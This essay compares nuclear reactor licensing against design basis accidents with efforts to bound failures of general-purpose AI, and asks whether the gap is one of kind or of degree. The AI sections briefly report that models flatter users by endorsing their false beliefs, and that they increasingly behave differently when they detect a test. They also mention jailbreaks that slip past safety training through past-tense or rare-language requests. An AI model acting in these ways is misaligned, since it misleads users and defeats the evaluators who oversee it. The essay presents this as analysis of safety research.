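# Whether AI's unbounded failure space differs from nuclear's in kind or only in degree

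## How reactors are licensed against a list of accidents, and what "different in kind" would mean

A design basis accident is a hypothetical accident that a nuclear reactor must withstand before a regulator will license it. Designers analyse a few dozen such accidents and lesser upsets for each plant. Regulators treat these as representative of the plant's failure space, which is every way it could fail, including ways no one has thought of.

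Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether anything similar could work for general-purpose AI. These are trained systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, that can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for. Some writers hold that nobody can draw up a representative set of accidents for such systems, because their inputs are open-ended, their capabilities appear unexpectedly and their failures take new forms. Others reply that nuclear engineers never had a complete list either and repaired theirs after repeated surprises, so AI is merely younger. The disagreement depends partly on what the reactor list is, which is easy to misunderstand.

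### From causes to a calculation

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Its *Standard Review Plan* (2007), the manual NRC staff use to check applications, sets out the method. The analysis starts from initiating events, which are the first departures from normal operation from which an accident may develop, such as a pump stopping, a valve sticking open or the grid connection failing. Listing these events takes a lot of work. A manual from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency in Vienna, has about thirteen pages of example lists for the pressurised water reactor alone, and a separate section on the completeness of such lists. GE Vernova's *Identification, Categorisation, and Grouping of Postulated Initiating Events and Accident Scenarios* is a whole chapter of the safety report for a single new design, the BWRX-300.

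The applicant then sorts the events by how often they should occur. Some, such as a loss of grid power, will probably happen at least once in the plant's life, while others, such as the rupture of a main coolant pipe, probably never will. The NRC wants roughly the same risk from each, measured as frequency multiplied by consequences. So the fuel must stay intact and the pressure below 110 per cent of its design value in a common event, but the core may be ruined in a rare accident as long as radiation doses outside the site stay within limits.

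Events are also sorted by their effect on the plant into seven types: too much heat drawn from the reactor's coolant, too little heat drawn from it, too little coolant flow, a disturbance of the nuclear reaction, too much coolant, too little coolant, and a release of radioactivity from a subsystem. This groups events that have quite different causes, so that they can be compared. Within each type, the analyst looks for the bounding case, the event that comes closest to breaking a limit, and can drop the milder ones.

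The worst case depends on which limit the applicant is checking. When a plant's turbine suddenly shuts down, for example, one set of starting conditions gives the highest pressure in the coolant system and another leaves the fuel with the least margin against overheating, so the applicant has to analyze both sets. NRC reviewers accept comparisons between events of the same type fairly readily, but they ask for more justification when an applicant argues that an event of one type covers an accident of another.

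The analyst then assumes a single failure in the safety equipment, choosing the one that does the most damage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* defines a single failure to include several breakdowns with one cause. For example, if an emergency generator does not start, the pumps that depend on it are lost too, and the remaining equipment must still do the job. Other assumptions are also pessimistic. The applicant normally takes credit only for equipment built to safety-grade standards, and assumes that it responds as slowly as its specification allows. Finally, the applicant compares the results of a computer calculation with fixed limits.

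### The largest pipe breaks

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. For the best-known design basis accident, engineers assume a "double-ended rupture", in which the largest pipe in this circuit breaks completely and at once, and water pours out of both ends. Within seconds, most of the water escapes as steam and spray. The chain reaction stops because it needs the water to slow neutrons, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at around 6 or 7 per cent of full power. The fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If the tubes get hot enough, they react with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. The emergency cooling system has to get water back over the fuel before the tubes fall apart.

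The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* sets five requirements. The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The other two requirements are not numerical. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the plant must keep removing the decay heat for as long as the fuel produces it.

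The applicant uses a model to calculate the peak temperature, since nobody breaks a pipe in a working power station to measure it. The applicant can build in caution by using a prescribed set of modelling features. Alternatively, it can model the accident realistically, compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability of staying under the limits with that uncertainty included. If a licensee finds an error that shifts the calculated peak by more than 50°F, it must tell the NRC within 30 days.

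This one accident is meant to cover many others. A break can have any size from a pinhole to the full width of the pipe, at any point along the circuit, so there are infinitely many possible breaks. A smaller break can be worse than the largest one, because it can keep the pressure too high for some of the emergency pumps to deliver water. The applicant must therefore calculate enough sizes and locations to be confident of having found the most severe break. The calculation begins with the pipe already open, so it hardly matters whether corrosion, a bad weld, metal fatigue or a load dropped from a crane opened it. In most cases, the analysis therefore covers the result of a break even if the engineer never thought of its cause.

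The exception is a cause that breaks the pipe and the safety equipment together. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC expects that an earthquake strong enough to break the main coolant system would also disable several of the redundant systems meant to cope with the break. A pipe rupture plus a single failure is not a worst case that covers such an earthquake.

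A bounding case is more like a test load on a bridge than a forecast. For the accidents used to calculate radiation doses in the control room, the NRC describes the assumed conditions as "conservative surrogates" that generally do not match any actual accident sequence.

Regulators decide where the list stops partly on the basis of probability. Under the same proposal, plant owners could choose to treat the largest pipe breaks as beyond-design-basis accidents, more severe than those the plant is licensed to withstand. To set the dividing line, the NRC took the break size that experts judged likely about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation and raised it to allow for uncertainty. It relied on expert judgement because data and models were insufficient. Owners would still have to show that the plant could cope with the larger breaks, but they would not have to assume a further single failure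 or the loss of outside power. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Three things called a list

People who argue about "the reactor accident list" may mean any of three lists. The first contains the causes, called initiating events, and there can be hundreds of them. The second contains the bounding cases, the much smaller number of accidents that analysts work through in full. The third sets fixed upper limits on a handful of quantities, such as cladding temperature. Completeness, or leaving out nothing important, means something different for each list.

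Let x be an accident, b the bounding case analysed for its group, q a quantity such as peak cladding temperature, and L the limit on q. The safety argument holds only if three conditions are met. First, every important x must belong to some group. Second, q(x) ≤ q(b) ≤ L must hold, so that b is the worst case in its group and still stays within the limit. Third, q ≤ L must mean that the core is in fact safe.

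Missing a cause is often harmless, because a forgotten cause usually leads to a familiar effect, but missing a bounding case is more serious. For example, a fault common to the whole shutdown system could stop the control rods from going in when the reactor needs to shut down after an ordinary upset. The single-failure assumption excludes this fault, so no design basis accident covers it. The NRC classes it as beyond the design basis and deals with it under a separate rule.

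The list of limits can also be wrong, as it was for the pipe break. When the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the temperature and oxidation limits in 1973, it explained that they would keep the cladding intact enough to hold the fuel pellets in separate rods that water could easily cool. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) also describes both limits as surrogates for a coolable core. But the commission did not know that fuel kept in a reactor for long enough can crumble during such an accident. In April 2006, researchers at the Halden reactor in Norway put a piece of very heavily used fuel through a simulated loss of coolant. More than 40 per cent of it turned nearly to powder, and a large amount escaped through a split in the cladding. The NRC's 2026 proposal recounts other experiments, which showed that cladding can become brittle even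 within the 1973 limits.

This was less serious for reactors than it sounds, because the Halden sample had seen far heavier use than American plants allow. NRC researchers concluded in 2008 that the existing cap on fuel use was probably low enough to prevent significant loss of fuel, and in 2015 the staff saw no imminent safety concern. The plants had stayed inside an envelope, the range of conditions within which a system has been shown to be safe, and the newly discovered behaviour lay mostly outside it. This limit on operation had protected engineers even though they had not understood its full importance.

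The official rules acknowledge gaps of this sort. The General Design Criteria, which date from 1971, are the minimum requirements that US regulators set for water-cooled reactors. Their introduction, still in force in August 2026, states that their development is "not yet complete". It names four unfinished matters: whether to design against single failures of passive parts, such as pipes, in fluid systems; how much redundancy and diversity those systems need; what type, size and orientation of pipe break to assume; and what to do about redundant parts that fail together for a shared reason. The last two are central to the method. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant must still deal with all four, even though the criteria do not spell out how.

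The introduction describes a set of design requirements, rather than a list of accidents, as incomplete. This is still good evidence that regulators have licensed reactors for half a century without believing they had written everything down. It is not evidence that the omissions were safe, or that an industry with a different technology could tolerate omissions of the same size.

### What AI developers have instead

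Developers of general-purpose AI keep lists of dangers to test new models for, such as giving help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and of inputs that made earlier models misbehave. These lists resemble the nuclear engineer's list of causes, but the later steps in reactor licensing have no equivalent for AI. No developer can show that one test is the worst case in its group, so that passing it would show the model can pass the rest. A model that refuses an alarming request may comply with a milder one in odd wording. There is also no agreed measure for an AI system, comparable to cladding temperature in a reactor core, with a value below which the whole system counts as safe.

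Part of the reason is how developers make these systems. An engineer can calculate the temperature of a fuel rod from equations tested by experiment, whereas a developer trains a model on enormous amounts of data and then finds out what it does largely by running it on a sample of tasks. Users will soon give it tasks outside that sample.

### Kind, degree and the size of the categories

Neither side disputes that AI has no design basis at present, but they disagree about why. If the difference is one of kind, AI lacks something that makes reactor failures boundable, and experience alone would not supply it. If the difference is one of degree, AI has the same limitation as reactors to a greater extent, and experience would reduce it.

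Those who claim a difference in kind must therefore show both that reactors have something AI lacks and that more experience with AI could not supply it. Reactors have decades of operating records, for instance, but experience supplies those, so their absence is a difference in degree, however large. A difference in kind could still be temporary, because a new theory of how trained systems behave, or a new way of building them, might provide what years of use could not. Neither definition ranks the two technologies by danger, since a technology can have failures that nobody is able to bound and still do little harm.

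Comparing the two lists can mislead, because any list looks more complete when its categories are broader. The NRC manual of 2007 sorts 31 examples of upsets and accidents into the seven types. The draft revision, NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023), keeps the seven types with small changes of wording but changes the examples. It now lists the bursting of a steam generator tube and the dropping of a fuel cask among the postulated accidents, for instance. Neither was a new discovery, since the examples were never exhaustive. The list therefore looks long finished to someone counting types, even though its events are still being edited. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which coolant escaped through a stuck valve, destroyed the reactor core even though it fits under "too little coolant".

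Any list of failures becomes complete if its categories are broad enough. "The core overheats or it does not" is a complete list for a reactor, and "the system causes harm by misuse or by malfunction" is close to complete for AI. Both are useless for licensing. As the notation above shows, when an analyst merges two categories of accidents, the worst case in the merged category is at least as bad as the worst in either original. Broader categories therefore make it easier to claim that the list is complete, but harder to show that the system withstands the worst accident in each category. With the single category "all accidents", the bounding case is the worst accident possible, and no design could pass.

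A fair comparison must classify reactor and AI failures at the same level of detail. Comparing seven types of reactor upset with thousands of individual prompts that have tricked a chatbot does not show that AI fails in more ways, and categories as broad as "misuse" or "malfunction" could hide new kinds of AI failure. A useful category is one in which a single calculation or test can cover the other members. A surprise can then be either an unfamiliar cause whose effects an existing bounding case already covers, or an event that no existing case covers. Reactors have produced both, so a count of surprises that does not separate them cannot settle whether the difference is one of kind or degree.

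## The case for a difference in kind: open-ended inputs, unexpected capabilities and new forms of failure

The view that AI failures differ in kind from reactor failures is scattered across writing on other subjects, such as cybersecurity, model testing and the risk of human extinction. It combines four claims: users can give a general-purpose model any input, new models turn out to have abilities that nobody designed, they fail in ways that earlier systems did not, and a model has no fixed use or setting from which an analyst could work out its hazards.

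Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison with reactors in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They wanted a model of defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, that developers of the most capable AI systems could copy, and they decided against using nuclear power as the template. They wrote that reactors come in a fairly small number of well-understood designs and that accidents usually follow the same course, in which the core melts and then radioactive material spreads. In AI and cybersecurity, systems and their pathways to failure are "much more varied". Operators can also put a reactor into a safe state by shutting it down, and engineers can more easily estimate how often hardware will break than how often software will misbehave.

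This comparison is a little unfair to AI. "The core melts and radioactive material spreads" is a very broad description, and an equally broad description of AI failures would make them look few too. Ee and colleagues did not count failures on either side, and "more varied" describes a difference of degree. Their choice of cybersecurity as the better model is more interesting. After decades of experience, people who defend computer networks still face about 20,000 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in common software each year. So whatever makes failures hard to list is not unique to AI, and long experience has not removed it, although some of those vulnerabilities come simply from new software.

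### The argument from the number of inputs

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) gave an early statement of the claim that inputs are open-ended. Its example was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The game's makers had trained the model further for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, which gave them the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

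The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, gives more recent examples. People have got round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, or by writing in a language that is rare in the training data. The report concludes that testing before release "cannot anticipate all future failure modes".

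The number of possible inputs is easy to calculate. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000.

The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A developer who had tested a trillion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^30.

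Reactors do worse than AI on this measure. The pressure in a pipe, the temperature of the water, the size of a break and the moment when a pump stops can each take any value within a range. A reactor therefore has infinitely many possible states, whereas the number of prompts of a given length is finite. Regulators can still license reactors, so size alone does not settle whether AI's failure space differs in kind.

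A huge number of cases does not rule out learning from a sample, either. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. Similarly, if a developer picks n prompts at random from real use and the model fails on none of them, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, however many prompts are possible. For a million prompts, that limit is three in a million. But it holds only while people use the model as they did when the developer took the sample, and attackers deliberately look for the rare prompts that fail. Three in a million may also be too many, because a model that answers a billion prompts a day could then fail 3,000 times a day.

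Engineers can manage a reactor's infinitely many possible states because they can use the results for some states to infer something about others. Suppose they know that the peak temperature of the cladding changes by at most 1,000°F for each square metre added to the area of a pipe break (the number is invented). They calculate the temperature for eleven breaks, with areas of 0, 0.1, 0.2 square metres and so on up to 1. There are infinitely many possible break sizes in that range, but each is within 0.05 square metres of one they have calculated, so its peak temperature can be at most 50°F higher than the nearest result.

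In general, let q(x) be the peak temperature for break x, d(x, y) the difference in size between two breaks, and K the fastest rate at which temperature can change with size. Then

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y),

and calculations spaced s apart leave an uncertainty of at most K · s/2. The engineers have to establish K by theory and experiment, and they can get it wrong.

Engineers can sometimes verify a system without testing every possible input. A computer circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38, but engineers can prove that it is correct because it applies the same known rule to every digit.

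Neither approach works for a language model at present. A small change in wording, such as a different tense, can turn a refusal into an answer, so testers cannot safely infer the model's response to one prompt from its response to a similar one. If d counts the words that differ between two prompts, K is so large that the inequality is useless. No one has extracted a rule from a large model that, like the adder's, accounts for its behaviour on all inputs.

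### What the argument needs

The argument therefore needs a further premise, about whether cases can stand in for one another. Let X be the set of all situations that a system may meet in use, whether or not anyone has thought of them, and let h(x) be the harm that results in situation x. The premise has two parts:

1. Nobody can now divide X into a manageable number of groups and choose a case b from each, so as to show that h(x) ≤ h(b) for every x in the group. The groups must be narrow enough that a useful system could pass the tests.
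2. More testing and use would not, on their own, make this possible.

The word "show" matters because any finite set of prompts has a worst member, so a bounding case always exists in the mathematical sense. Developers do not know which prompt it is and have no argument that would let them recognise it. The requirement that groups be narrow rules out a single catch-all group.

Without the second part, the argument shows only that AI is at an early stage, and most of the evidence its supporters offer concerns the first part. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists "cannot yet" give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, and contrast this with "mature" safety-critical industries. Someone who believes AI is merely younger than nuclear power could accept both statements. Bengio and colleagues also remark that tests cannot anticipate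 every failure mode, which would be just as true of reactors.

The claims about capabilities, new failures and the lack of a fixed use are best read as reasons for believing this premise.

### Abilities that nobody designed

Ganguli and colleagues argued that a large model's overall performance is predictable but its specific skills are not. Developers measure overall performance by "loss", which is how badly the model predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as they add computing power, data and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. But loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any single skill is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

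Three-digit addition is a clear example of an ability that appeared to improve abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, when guessing would give 25 per cent. The 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 per cent. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way they score the tests.

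In their own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants from a set of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. Nobody had built the models to do this, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a risk score that had already been criticised for racial bias. When the description gave the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

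In this case, accuracy rose with model size without a sudden jump, and above about 12 billion parameters the bias rose smoothly too. A developer who had thought of the test could have predicted both. The ability was a surprise only because nobody thought to look for it, so better forecasting of known skills would not have helped. The toxicity of the models' text also increased smoothly with size, which suggests that developers can track some harmful tendencies once they decide to measure them.

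Both sorts of surprise make it harder to group cases. The situations in X depend partly on what a model can do, so a list that covered last year's model may leave out whole groups for this year's. Reactor designs change as well, and a new design needs a new analysis, as the BWRX-300 did. But the designer of a larger reactor can calculate how the extra size will affect fuel temperature. Ganguli and colleagues warned, by contrast, that tests on small models may miss abilities, including harmful ones, that only large models have. Their evidence comes from models now several generations old. The addition figures are also less alarming than they first look, because the 13-billion-parameter model had already begun to get some sums right.

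### New failures, or new causes of old ones

Some of the failures that writers describe as new are new only in their cause. The past-tense trick, for example, gets a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse, which every developer had already anticipated as a failure. To nuclear engineers, this would be something like a pipe breaking for a reason they had not thought of, except that AI developers have no bounding case to cover it.

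Other failures are harder to dismiss in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which models trained further to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, endorsing users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks were about the same as those of the more reliable models, so the benchmarks did not reveal that training for tone had reduced accuracy. The 1973 cladding limits had a similar weakness, but nuclear researchers knew which physical property those limits were supposed to protect and could design an experiment to check it.

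Go is a useful test because it lacks the open-ended inputs that people usually blame for AI's unexpected failures. The board has 361 points and the rules fit on a page. There are about 10^170 legal positions, far fewer than there are prompts of 1,000 tokens. KataGo, a Go program, was much stronger than any human player when researchers found a style of play that consistently defeated it and that amateurs could learn. Its excellent record against strong opponents had not revealed this weakness. So a trained system can have a serious failure that its developers do not foresee, even when its inputs are simple and its purpose is fixed. This weakens the claim that open-ended inputs are the root of the problem. It also strengthens the case for a difference in kind, because it suggests that restricting a system to one narrow task would not be enough to bound its failures.

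Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use. This has no obvious counterpart in reactors, since a pump does not run better when it is being inspected.

### No fixed use to start from

Safety engineers normally begin by describing what a system is for. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional methods assume that designers work to precise specifications and that analysts can identify hazards systematically. In fault tree analysis, for example, an analyst starts from a harmful event and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst asks how each part could fail and what would follow. The paper argues that modern AI systems undermine nearly all of these assumptions.

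Looking for possible failures in a language model part by part is hopeless, because it has billions of parameters and no one can say what most of them do individually. Working backwards from a harmful event is more promising, but the analyst has to know which events to start from. A power reactor makes heat, and the public mainly fears that it will release radioactive material. Analysts can compare very different accidents by expressing their results as a radiation dose. A general-purpose model might give a patient bad advice, help a fraudster or break into a computer network, and these harms have no common unit.

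The settings in which AI is used are just as open, whereas a reactor stays on one site with a known history of earthquakes and floods. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models underlie applications in health care, finance and many other fields, which makes it very hard for a developer to know everything its model is doing, let alone test it all. A fault in one model can also appear in every application that depends on it.

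In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such proposals often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. This objection is weak evidence about accident lists, because it concerns weapons rather than power stations and the critics mostly had treaties and international agencies in mind. Hatz also argues that it doesn't defeat the comparison, since finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson in itself. Researchers in the review who looked at domestic safety rules, the group closest to reactor licensing, were fairly optimistic about adapting them.

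A developer can nominally narrow a model's use, but AI Dungeon shows that this may achieve little when users can still type anything and read whatever the model writes back. It would achieve more if the software around the model let it choose only among five approved replies, because an analyst could then examine all five. A model's generality therefore depends partly on how developers deploy it, and the claim about fixed uses applies fully only to models that developers release for any purpose, which include the best-known ones.

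The people who stress these difficulties don't generally dismiss nuclear engineering. Ee and colleagues recommended keeping its principles of independent, diverse and redundant layers. The previous edition of the international review, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists reactor control among the fields whose safety methods could help with general-purpose AI.

### What Fermi knew

None of this supports the second part of the premise, that experience alone would not help. The best argument for it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that building AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, about the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built from uranium and graphite under the stands of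 a Chicago sports ground in 1942.

Fermi's pile had no containment building and was in the middle of a city, which is appalling by modern safety rules. But Fermi understood what it would do. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, the reaction dies away, and if each is larger, the reaction grows exponentially. On 2 December, Fermi ordered a control rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000. Each generation was then about 0.06 per cent larger than the last. Fermi knew that at around 0.65 per cent the reaction would grow too fast for anyone to stop, and he kept it far below that level.

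The earlier, smaller piles had leveled off, and a person who knew only those piles and had no theory of neutrons would have expected the big one to do the same. Building another hundred small piles would have made that person more confident without correcting the mistake, so experience alone cannot supply the missing understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in much the same position, "very, very far" from understanding their systems as Fermi understood his. Bengio and colleagues give some support to this pessimism about current understanding. They report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the techniques for looking inside models rest on major simplifying assumptions.

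The story does less to explain why power reactors are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Fermi, by running the pile at very low power, avoided many complications that arise in reactors powerful enough to be profitable. Nobody could have predicted from neutron theory that a valve at Three Mile Island would stick. Physicists with an excellent theory could also leave something out. In the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, the explosion was about three times as large as expected because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert.

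In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call nuclear power plants "dramatically simpler to manage" than smarter-than-human AI. Most of their reasons, such as that weapons do not make plans or improve themselves, compare such AI with nuclear weapons and so apply only loosely to reactors or to current models. They also say AI has an advantage in that people who really understood how to build it could choose much about how it works, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor.

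Scientists can gain such understanding quickly. In 1939, Fermi thought the odds were about nine to one against a chain reaction in uranium, and less than four years later he was running one. He learned a lot from small piles in between, but only because he already knew from theory what to measure in them.

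## The case for a difference of degree: how surprises built the reactor accident list

Fermi could predict from neutron theory how his pile would behave, but the theory did not give later engineers a list of possible accidents. They assembled one over about sixty years, often after something had gone wrong. Anyone who thinks AI differs from nuclear power only in degree can point to this history, but how well it supports that view depends on what kind of surprises these accidents were. Some had never been properly analysed, while others had already appeared in an official study that regulators had not acted on.

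### The maximum credible accident

In the late 1940s, the experts who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on reactor safety relied on distance instead of a list. Led by the physicist Edward Teller, they proposed that nobody should live within R miles of a reactor, where

R = 0.01 × √P

and P is the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the nuclear weapons site in Washington State, therefore needed an empty zone of 5 miles. A large modern power reactor, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17. The committee explained that its own ignorance made such caution necessary. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history written for the NRC, describes how the rule soon became unworkable even at Hanford, where the zones stretched past the edge of the site.

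General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to rely on a calculation instead of distance. In 1953 its head of statistics proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes and combining their probabilities. Eight months later, the company realised that it could not get realistic figures this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. In the mid-1960s, a contractor told the AEC that a catastrophic accident would happen somewhere between once in 10^8 and once in 10^16 years. The longer interval is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC didn't believe the estimate, and attributed much of the error to accidents in which several parts fail for the same reason.

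Meanwhile, the AEC needed a way to judge where companies could build reactors. Its siting rules of 1962 used a "maximum credible accident". Applicants assumed that the core melted and immediately released all of its noble gases, half of its iodine and 1 per cent of its solid material into the containment, the strong building around the reactor. They then calculated how much radiation people outside would receive from leaks, assuming that the containment would hold.

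Reactors then grew much faster than anyone's experience of running them. According to an NRC history, designs went from 500 to 1,000 megawatts of electricity in the late 1960s, when the reactors already running produced about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1963 and 1969, the AEC issued 38 construction permits for units larger than Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt plant in New Jersey that was still unfinished.

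The AEC's safety advisers worried that a melted core in one of these bigger plants might break through the containment. At their urging, the AEC set up a task force in 1966 under William Ergen, a former member of the advisory committee. The task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable, but that if a pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed, the accident could breach the containment. NRC's 2025 *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* treats this as a turning point, because regulators could no longer assume the containment would hold no matter what happened inside it.

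Safety now depended much more on emergency cooling, and the AEC adopted the cladding limits for it in 1973, six years after Ergen's report. NRC's *No Undue Risk*, another history of reactor regulation, describes a bitter argument during those six years, in which critics accused the AEC of holding back research that cast doubt on the cooling systems. The new limits were strict enough that some designers significantly changed their fuel assemblies, and one utility closed an older plant rather than upgrade it.

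Analysts found this gap by asking what would change in a larger reactor, rather than through a core meltdown, so the episode is evidence for foresight as well as for learning by surprise. The gap was serious because the maximum credible accident was supposed to represent all the others, yet it left out the case in which the last barrier fails.

### Browns Ferry

Engineers had also assumed that their separate safety systems would fail separately. Some Canadian targets from 1961 show why this was so attractive. They appear in *Design Basis Accidents* (2009), a Canadian course text that the reactor engineer Snell co-wrote. George Laurence, a Canadian reactor official, wanted disasters to happen less than once in 100,000 years, which nobody could check by waiting. He therefore split the disaster into three failures. The normal equipment could fail once in 10 years, a protective system such as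 the shutdown rods on 1 demand in 100, and the containment on 1 demand in 100. Multiplying these gives

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year.

Operators could check each of the three numbers within a few years by testing or experience. But multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent. If one event can disable all three systems, the true figure is at least the frequency of that event.

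On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it the most serious accident to a commercial water-cooled reactor in the country up to then. Operators lost seven of the eleven valves they needed to keep the pressure low, and after five and a half hours lost the other four. The only pump still able to replace the water boiling away was meant for moving the control rods, and it was too small for the job in the long run. Staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

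The NRC issued a fire protection rule in 1980, five years after the fire, and paid for research into how fires spread and what they damage. But the plant's builders had already been required to keep the cables of duplicate systems apart, and Lewis and colleagues found that they had not done so. For that part of the problem, regulators needed better inspection more than a longer accident list.

Adding the fire to the list was also harder than it sounds. Analysts working for the NRC tried to calculate how close the plant had come to a meltdown, and arrived at 1 chance in 300. One step was to ask how likely it was that the last four valves would fail sooner than they did, when the reactor was hotter and needed more water. The analysts treated the failure as random, with an average time of 5.5 hours, which gives

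P(failure within 5.5 hours) = 1 − e^(−5.5/5.5) = 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 per cent.

In fact, the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they stopped because operators had used them so often that the tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to seeing a car go 250 miles on a full tank of petrol and concluding that it has about a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next tank. The analysts looked at the right accident but calculated a wrong number from it because they did not use what was known about how the valves failed.

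### Whether the Reactor Safety Study had found everything

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, meaning that it listed accident sequences and estimated how often each would occur and what harm it would do. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which involved 60 people and took three years. His team used fault trees, a method that General Electric lacked in 1953 and that engineers later developed for missiles and aircraft. They also used event trees, which start from a first failure and branch according to whether each safety system works. They concluded that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation.

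One question in the study's summary is how anyone could know that the team had included all accidents. The team replied that it could draw on more than 20 years of work on reactor accidents, and that it had also analysed failures nobody had considered before, such as the bursting of the reactor vessel. Its other reasons for confidence were that it had located every significant source of radioactivity in a plant, that a large release could happen only if fuel melted, and that physicists knew what could cause fuel to melt. The team admitted that it could not prove it had covered every sequence, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

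Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of the study, to review it. They reported in September 1978 that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing up such trees. In their view, analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They called an omission significant if including it would at least double the total risk.

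This standard is easy to write down. Let K be the risk from all the accidents on the list and M the risk from those missing from it. The list is complete enough if

K + M < 2K, which is the same as M < K.

So a list can omit thousands of accidents and still pass if they are rare or mild enough, but a single omission can also make it fail. Lewis and colleagues measured completeness by risk because the number of omitted accidents is a poor measure of it.

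Analysts cannot add up the risk from accidents nobody has thought of, so the reviewers used two kinds of indirect evidence. In the three years since the study, analysts had recalculated several sequences but had found no new one that doubled the risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years without near misses of an unfamiliar type, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. Some of the reviewers concluded that the missing accidents might multiply the risk by a small number, but not by ten. Some admitted to a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever be so confident about a system as complicated as a nuclear power station.

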